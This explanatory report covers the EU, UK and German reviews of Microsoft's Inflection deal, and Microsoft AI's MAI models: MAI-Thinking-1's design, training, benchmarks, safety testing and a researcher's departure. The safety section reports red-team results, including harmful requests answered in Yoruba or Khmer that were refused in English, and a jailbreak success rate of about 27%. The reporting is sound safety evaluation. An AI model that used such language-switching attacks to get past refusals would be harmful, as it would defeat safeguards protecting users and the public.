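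On 3 September, however, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the biotechnology companies Illumina and Grail that a state cannot refer a merger which its own law gives it no power to review. All seven states withdrew their requests, and on 18 September, the day before its deadline, the European Commission (2024) announced that it would take no decision. The ruling settled a dispute about the Commission's power to accept such referrals, which critics had called overreach. According to The Star's *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, EU says* (2024), the Commission had defended this power as a check on "killer acquisitions", in which large companies buy start-ups to shut them down.

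The European Commission considered the deal a merger, or "concentration" in EU law. It said Microsoft had obtained everything necessary to take over Inflection's position in foundation models and chatbots, while Inflection had announced a move into a different activity, its AI studio. The Commission saw this move as evidence that Inflection was leaving its old markets, whereas Microsoft had used the studio to argue to the UK authority that Inflection's business had not changed.

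The Dutch competition authority, ACM, made one of the requests. In *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft*, it said it feared that Microsoft had eliminated an innovative newcomer. It described Pi as a success whose user base had grown substantially in a short time, which is hard to reconcile with the CMA's figures for early 2024. But ACM was explaining why it wanted an investigation, and its chairman said any harm to Dutch consumers remained to be seen.

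After the Commission stepped back, Germany's Federal Cartel Office, the Bundeskartellamt, considered whether it could review the deal. German law covers takeovers worth more than €400 million even if the target has little turnover, provided that it has substantial operations in Germany. In *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (29 November 2024), the Bundeskartellamt found that hiring the staff and securing the use of Inflection's technology amounted to a de facto takeover. It also found that the price was above €400 million, which supports press reports of a large payment. But Pi had too few German users, so the authority closed the case.

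| Authority | Was it a merger? | Could it act? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA | Yes, Microsoft acquired an enterprise | Yes, through the share of supply test | Cleared |
| European Commission | Yes, a concentration | No, after the states withdrew their requests | No decision |
| Bundeskartellamt | Yes, a de facto takeover | No, too few users in Germany | Closed |
| FTC | No published finding | Yes, even without a filing | No published outcome |

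The European authorities agreed on the nature of the deal and differed mainly in their powers. Germany could not review it because the target itself must have substantial operations there, and Pi had too few users. In Britain, Pi's tiny share was enough for a review because the CMA added it to ChatGPT's. Only the CMA assessed the deal's effect on competition, so its clearance is the only published finding on whether the deal did any harm.

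Some of the authorities have since sought wider powers. ACM wants to be able to call in individual deals below the normal thresholds, which would also let it refer them to the Commission again. The Bundeskartellamt's president, Andreas Mundt, has suggested lowering the German value threshold to €300 million and considering a target's possible future activities, according to LexBlog. The law firm Torys (2026) reports that the Commission is encouraging member states to refer license-and-hire deals below the usual thresholds. Under the Illumina ruling, a state can refer a deal only if its own law allows it to review that deal.

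## Simonyan's role in training Microsoft's MAI models

When Simonyan joined Microsoft in March 2024, his division ran Copilot on OpenAI's models. By June 2026, the division had trained its own model with almost a trillion parameters. Microsoft presents its MAI (Microsoft AI) models as team efforts, so readers have to infer Simonyan's part in them mostly from his job title.

### The first models

In May 2024, seven weeks after the appointment, The Information reported that Microsoft was training a language model called MAI-1, with about 500 billion parameters. Suleyman was overseeing the project. The model was reportedly new rather than carried over from Inflection, although the licence would have let Microsoft build on the start-up's technology. Simonyan may well have directed the training, but that is a guess based on his title as Suleyman's chief scientist.

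Microsoft AI released MAI-1-preview in August 2025 and called it the first foundation model it had trained from start to finish. The model used a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the network's many specialised parts. Microsoft trained it on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips, fewer than the 22,000 Inflection had once planned for its own cluster. Microsoft did not publish the parameter count or the amount of training data, so outsiders cannot calculate the compute. On LMArena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers, the model started in 13th place for text. Microsoft planned to try it for some text tasks in Copilot.

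The first speech and image models came out at about the same time. MAI-Voice-1 could generate a minute of audio in under a second on a single chip, and Microsoft used it for Copilot's spoken news summaries and podcasts. MAI-Image-1 followed in October 2025 and ranked among the top ten image models on LMArena.

### The OpenAI contract and the Superintelligence Team

In its contract with OpenAI, Microsoft had agreed not to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that performs at a human level, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025). Suleyman said in interviews that the contract had also capped the size of the models Microsoft could train, measured in arithmetic operations.

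In late October 2025, the two companies revised their agreement to let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners while keeping early access to OpenAI's best models. Suleyman called this a "best-of-both environment" in an interview with Fortune (2025). Compute thresholds would still limit Microsoft if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before anyone had declared that AGI existed, but the companies set them far above the largest systems of the time. Microsoft may therefore have had a contractual as well as a technical reason to train its later models without OpenAI's outputs.

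SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft provides update on its AI efforts following OpenAI partnership change* (2025) reported that Microsoft formed the MAI Superintelligence Team under Suleyman on 6 November. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human performance. Simonyan became the team's chief scientist, according to Fortune. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) called him chief scientist of Microsoft AI and listed him among the leaders who would shift their focus to the new effort. He may have held both titles. Suleyman expected Microsoft to need several years to be fully on the path to frontier research, and would not say how many chips the team had.

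### "Humanist superintelligence"

Suleyman made the public case for the team's aims in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025). He argued that an AI system designed to keep improving itself would need constant containment and alignment, so people would have to keep it under control and well disposed towards them. He wrote that nobody he had met could explain how to guarantee this. He proposed building systems for particular problems, with limits on their autonomy, which he expected to be easier to control than one system that could do everything.

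His main example was medicine, where Microsoft's MAI-DxO had solved 85% of a set of difficult diagnostic cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with about 20% for doctors. MAI-DxO coordinates existing language models, so its score is weak evidence of how capable the models Simonyan's team was training were.

Suleyman also wanted an AI companion for everyone that would help people learn, act and cope with everyday life. This very broad task fits less well with the idea of narrow systems. He proposed no test for when a system had become too general or too autonomous. He admitted that developers of less safe systems might move faster, and that preventing this would require companies and governments to coordinate.

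### How Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft AI announced seven models on 2 June 2026. The flagship, MAI-Thinking-1, is a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. The technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), lists "The Microsoft AI Team" as its author. Simonyan's name appears in the bibliography as a co-author of the paper on DeepMind's Gopher and of the Chinchilla study. The team filtered web pages with rules modelled on Gopher's, but both papers are standard references in the field, so the citations are not evidence that he shaped the model.

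The underlying model, MAI-Base-1, has 962 billion parameters but uses only 34.7 billion of them for any one token. Its 78 layers alternate between ordinary layers and mixture-of-experts layers, each with a router that picks 8 of 512 experts. Five out of six attention layers attend only to the last 512 tokens, which saves a lot of computation on long texts. After a later stage of training, the model could handle 256,000 tokens at once, which Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* estimates is a document of about 600 pages.

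The team chose between designs with what it calls a scaling ladder. It trained each candidate at several sizes, because many improvements that help small models fade as models grow. It then fitted a curve to the results of the existing design:

L = A × C⁻ᵅ + E

L and E mean the same as in the Chinchilla formula, C is the training cost, and A and α come from the fit. Solving for C gives the cost at which the existing design would reach a candidate's error:

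C = (A / (L − E))^(1/α)

Dividing this by the candidate's actual cost gives the candidate's efficiency gain, and a value above 1 favours the candidate. One candidate had experts in every layer, including one that all tokens shared. It scored 1.03 when the team measured cost in arithmetic operations, but 0.82 when they measured it in time. The team kept the existing design because it reached the same error in 18% less time, despite needing slightly more arithmetic.

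Pre-training used 30 trillion tokens, and a second phase with more science, mathematics and code added 3.55 trillion. The usual approximation of six operations per active parameter per token gives about 7 × 10²⁴ operations for both phases, less than the 10²⁵ that Inflection reported for Inflection-2. Although this estimate excludes the later reinforcement learning, and mixture-of-experts models generally get more out of each operation, the abilities of Microsoft's flagship did not come from an unusually large pre-training run.

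The team trained the model on about 865 tokens per active parameter in the main phase, far above the Chinchilla ratio of 20, because they were planning for heavy use.

The run used about 8,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips at a single site. Microsoft AI says that failures and slowdowns added 51 hours, and that the run went at 90% of its ideal speed. If those hours account for the other 10%, the main run lasted about 510 hours, or three weeks.

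### Data and post-training

Microsoft AI says it trained the model without distillation (training on another model's outputs). It excluded text written by language models from pre-training and tried to remove such text from the web pages it collected. The company argues that a model that imitates another is harder to steer and holds up less well in long reinforcement learning.

Other companies' models still helped to select the training text, though they did not generate any of it. The team used Alibaba's Qwen models to sort web pages and to score pages about code, and used a language model to choose which sections of scientific pages to keep. The team also used OpenAI's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, because it worked with Microsoft's existing tools, although tokenizers trained in-house had given somewhat better results.

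In post-training, the team used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. The team trained three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for coding and using software tools, and one for helpfulness and safety, and combined them into a single model. The base model started with no examples of step-by-step reasoning to copy. Scores kept rising over thousands of training steps, but each equal gain took several times as much training as the one before.

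### How good the model is

MAI-Thinking-1 solved 52.8% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which tests whether a model can fix problems in real software. The product page, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, calls this competitive with Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model from Anthropic. On the 2026 edition of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, it scored 94.5%. Microsoft also ran a wider set of tests on its own model and on Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6:

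| Test | MAI-Thinking-1 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 69 | 50 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA Verified) | 31 | 29 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 85 | 87 |
| Calling software tools (BFCL v3) | 72 | 76 |
| Long documents (GraphWalks) | 90 | 96 |
| Specialist medicine (MedXpertQA) | 43 | 49 |

The team dropped one long-document test, MRCR, on which its model scored 60% against a best published result of 95%. It justified this by showing that a much smaller model could score above 90% after training on 1,000 similar examples, so a high score might reflect such training more than ability. The argument is reasonable, but dropping the test also removed one of the model's worst results from the main comparison.

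Human raters compared the models' answers to 1,276 English-language tasks without knowing which model wrote each answer. They preferred MAI-Thinking-1 in 49% of its comparisons with Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet in 45%, with the rest tied. Against Opus 4.6, Microsoft's model won 43% and lost 52%. Its small lead over Sonnet came from shorter answers and better style, since the raters found no clear difference in accuracy. Some of the tasks came from Copilot users' conversations, which may have suited a model Microsoft built for its own products.

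By Microsoft's own figures, the model was already slightly behind Anthropic's larger one in June. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released considerably stronger models, so Microsoft's model is probably further behind the best systems in December 2026.

### The other models of June 2026

Suleyman announced smaller models for particular products at the same time. MAI-Code-1-Flash, a coding model with 5 billion active parameters, went into GitHub Copilot and the code editor VS Code. Microsoft says it is cheaper than Anthropic's small Haiku model. MAI-Image-2.5 creates and edits images, and scored higher than Google's Nano Banana Pro in the Arena ranking. MAI-Transcribe-1.5 turns speech into text in 43 languages, and MAI-Voice-2 generates speech in 15. The last two of the seven models are faster versions of the image and voice models.

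Microsoft also began offering customers versions trained further on records of their own work. It said a model adapted for Excel matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and was up to ten times more efficient. The announcement gave no test, so the claim is hard to judge, but it does show that Microsoft wanted to use its own models to do common tasks cheaply instead of paying for the strongest model available.

### Safety testing

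A new version of MAI-Thinking-1 could become a release candidate only if it passed a fixed set of safety tests and did no worse than the last accepted version. Microsoft AI set the pass mark relative to what its current training methods could achieve, at the point where more safety would cause too many needless refusals or reduce quality too much. The pass mark can therefore rise as methods improve, and it does not represent an absolute level of risk that Microsoft considers acceptable.

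Microsoft AI's internal testers also attacked the model directly, mostly in English, with more than 2,170 scenarios across 25 policy areas. Microsoft's separate AI Red Team and outside companies ran their own tests and found, for instance, that the model answered some harmful requests in Yoruba or Khmer that it refused in English. The developers added training data to reduce this. The most persistent automated attacks succeeded 26.8% of the time, about as often as against Sonnet 4.6 (26.4%) and Opus 4.6 (25.1%).

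Two omissions matter more for Suleyman's promise of controllable AI. The internal testers did not examine what the model might do when using software tools on its own, although the team had trained it to do so. Microsoft also omitted from this release structured tests of dangerous capabilities, such as whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

### Who leads the work now

Suleyman's responsibilities changed during 2026. In June, *The 33-year-old executive Satya Nadella is trusting to save Microsoft's AI strategy* (Herrera, 2026) described Jacob Andreou as leading the overhaul of Copilot, the product at the centre of Suleyman's job in 2024. On 27 August, *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) described Ali Farhadi as leading the Superintelligence team. Farhadi, who had previously run the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, described a long-term mission of making Microsoft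 self-sufficient in AI.

Farhadi therefore held the position that Suleyman had taken in November 2025. It is unclear whether Simonyan, who had been the team's chief scientist, stayed in that post under Farhadi, kept only his wider title at Microsoft AI, or left. The last dated confirmation of his position is in the Fortune and Axios reports of 6 November 2025.

### The AI Frontiers dispute

In early September 2026, Microsoft moved AI Frontiers, a group of about 50 people in its research division, into Microsoft AI. John Langford, a founder of the group, left within about two months. In *The End of AI Frontiers*, Langford (2026) blamed the "ex-Inflection leadership of MAI", whose philosophy he described as "scaling, and aggressively not research". He wrote that he could not get new ideas used there, or even seriously considered. He added that the group's other founding leaders seemed to have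 reached a similar conclusion.

Langford accepted that bigger models are better and that scaling brings more predictable returns than research, but he objected that Microsoft AI had given up research for scaling. He pointed to the Full Bandwidth Transformer, a design his group had worked on that feeds a model's results back into it. Experiments at ByteDance suggested that a variant might perform as well as a model twice its size. If so, it could halve the cost of training and running a model, in an industry whose investments are approaching a trillion dollars.

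The technical report from June supports part of this account. Microsoft AI wrote that it favours "simple, scalable recipes", and it took much of its architecture from designs that Google, Nvidia and DeepSeek had already published. It also put great effort into data, which Langford said was the main work left in a group that only scales. But the team tested many design choices, and it had reason to be wary of new ideas because their benefits often shrink in larger models. Testing the Full Bandwidth Transformer on the ladder could have shown whether it was an exception. Langford complains that nobody would seriously consider such ideas. The report can't confirm or refute this, because Microsoft published it three months before his group arrived.

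Langford was also describing the end of his own group, after a short time at Microsoft AI. O'Shei (2026), in *Closing AI Frontiers shows raw scale replacing research*, repeated the account and largely agreed with it, but relied on Langford's post and adds no independent evidence. Langford did not name the leaders he meant. His description could fit Suleyman, Simonyan or others from Inflection, so it is not evidence of what Simonyan thinks about research. Microsoft does not appear to have replied publicly as of early December 2026.
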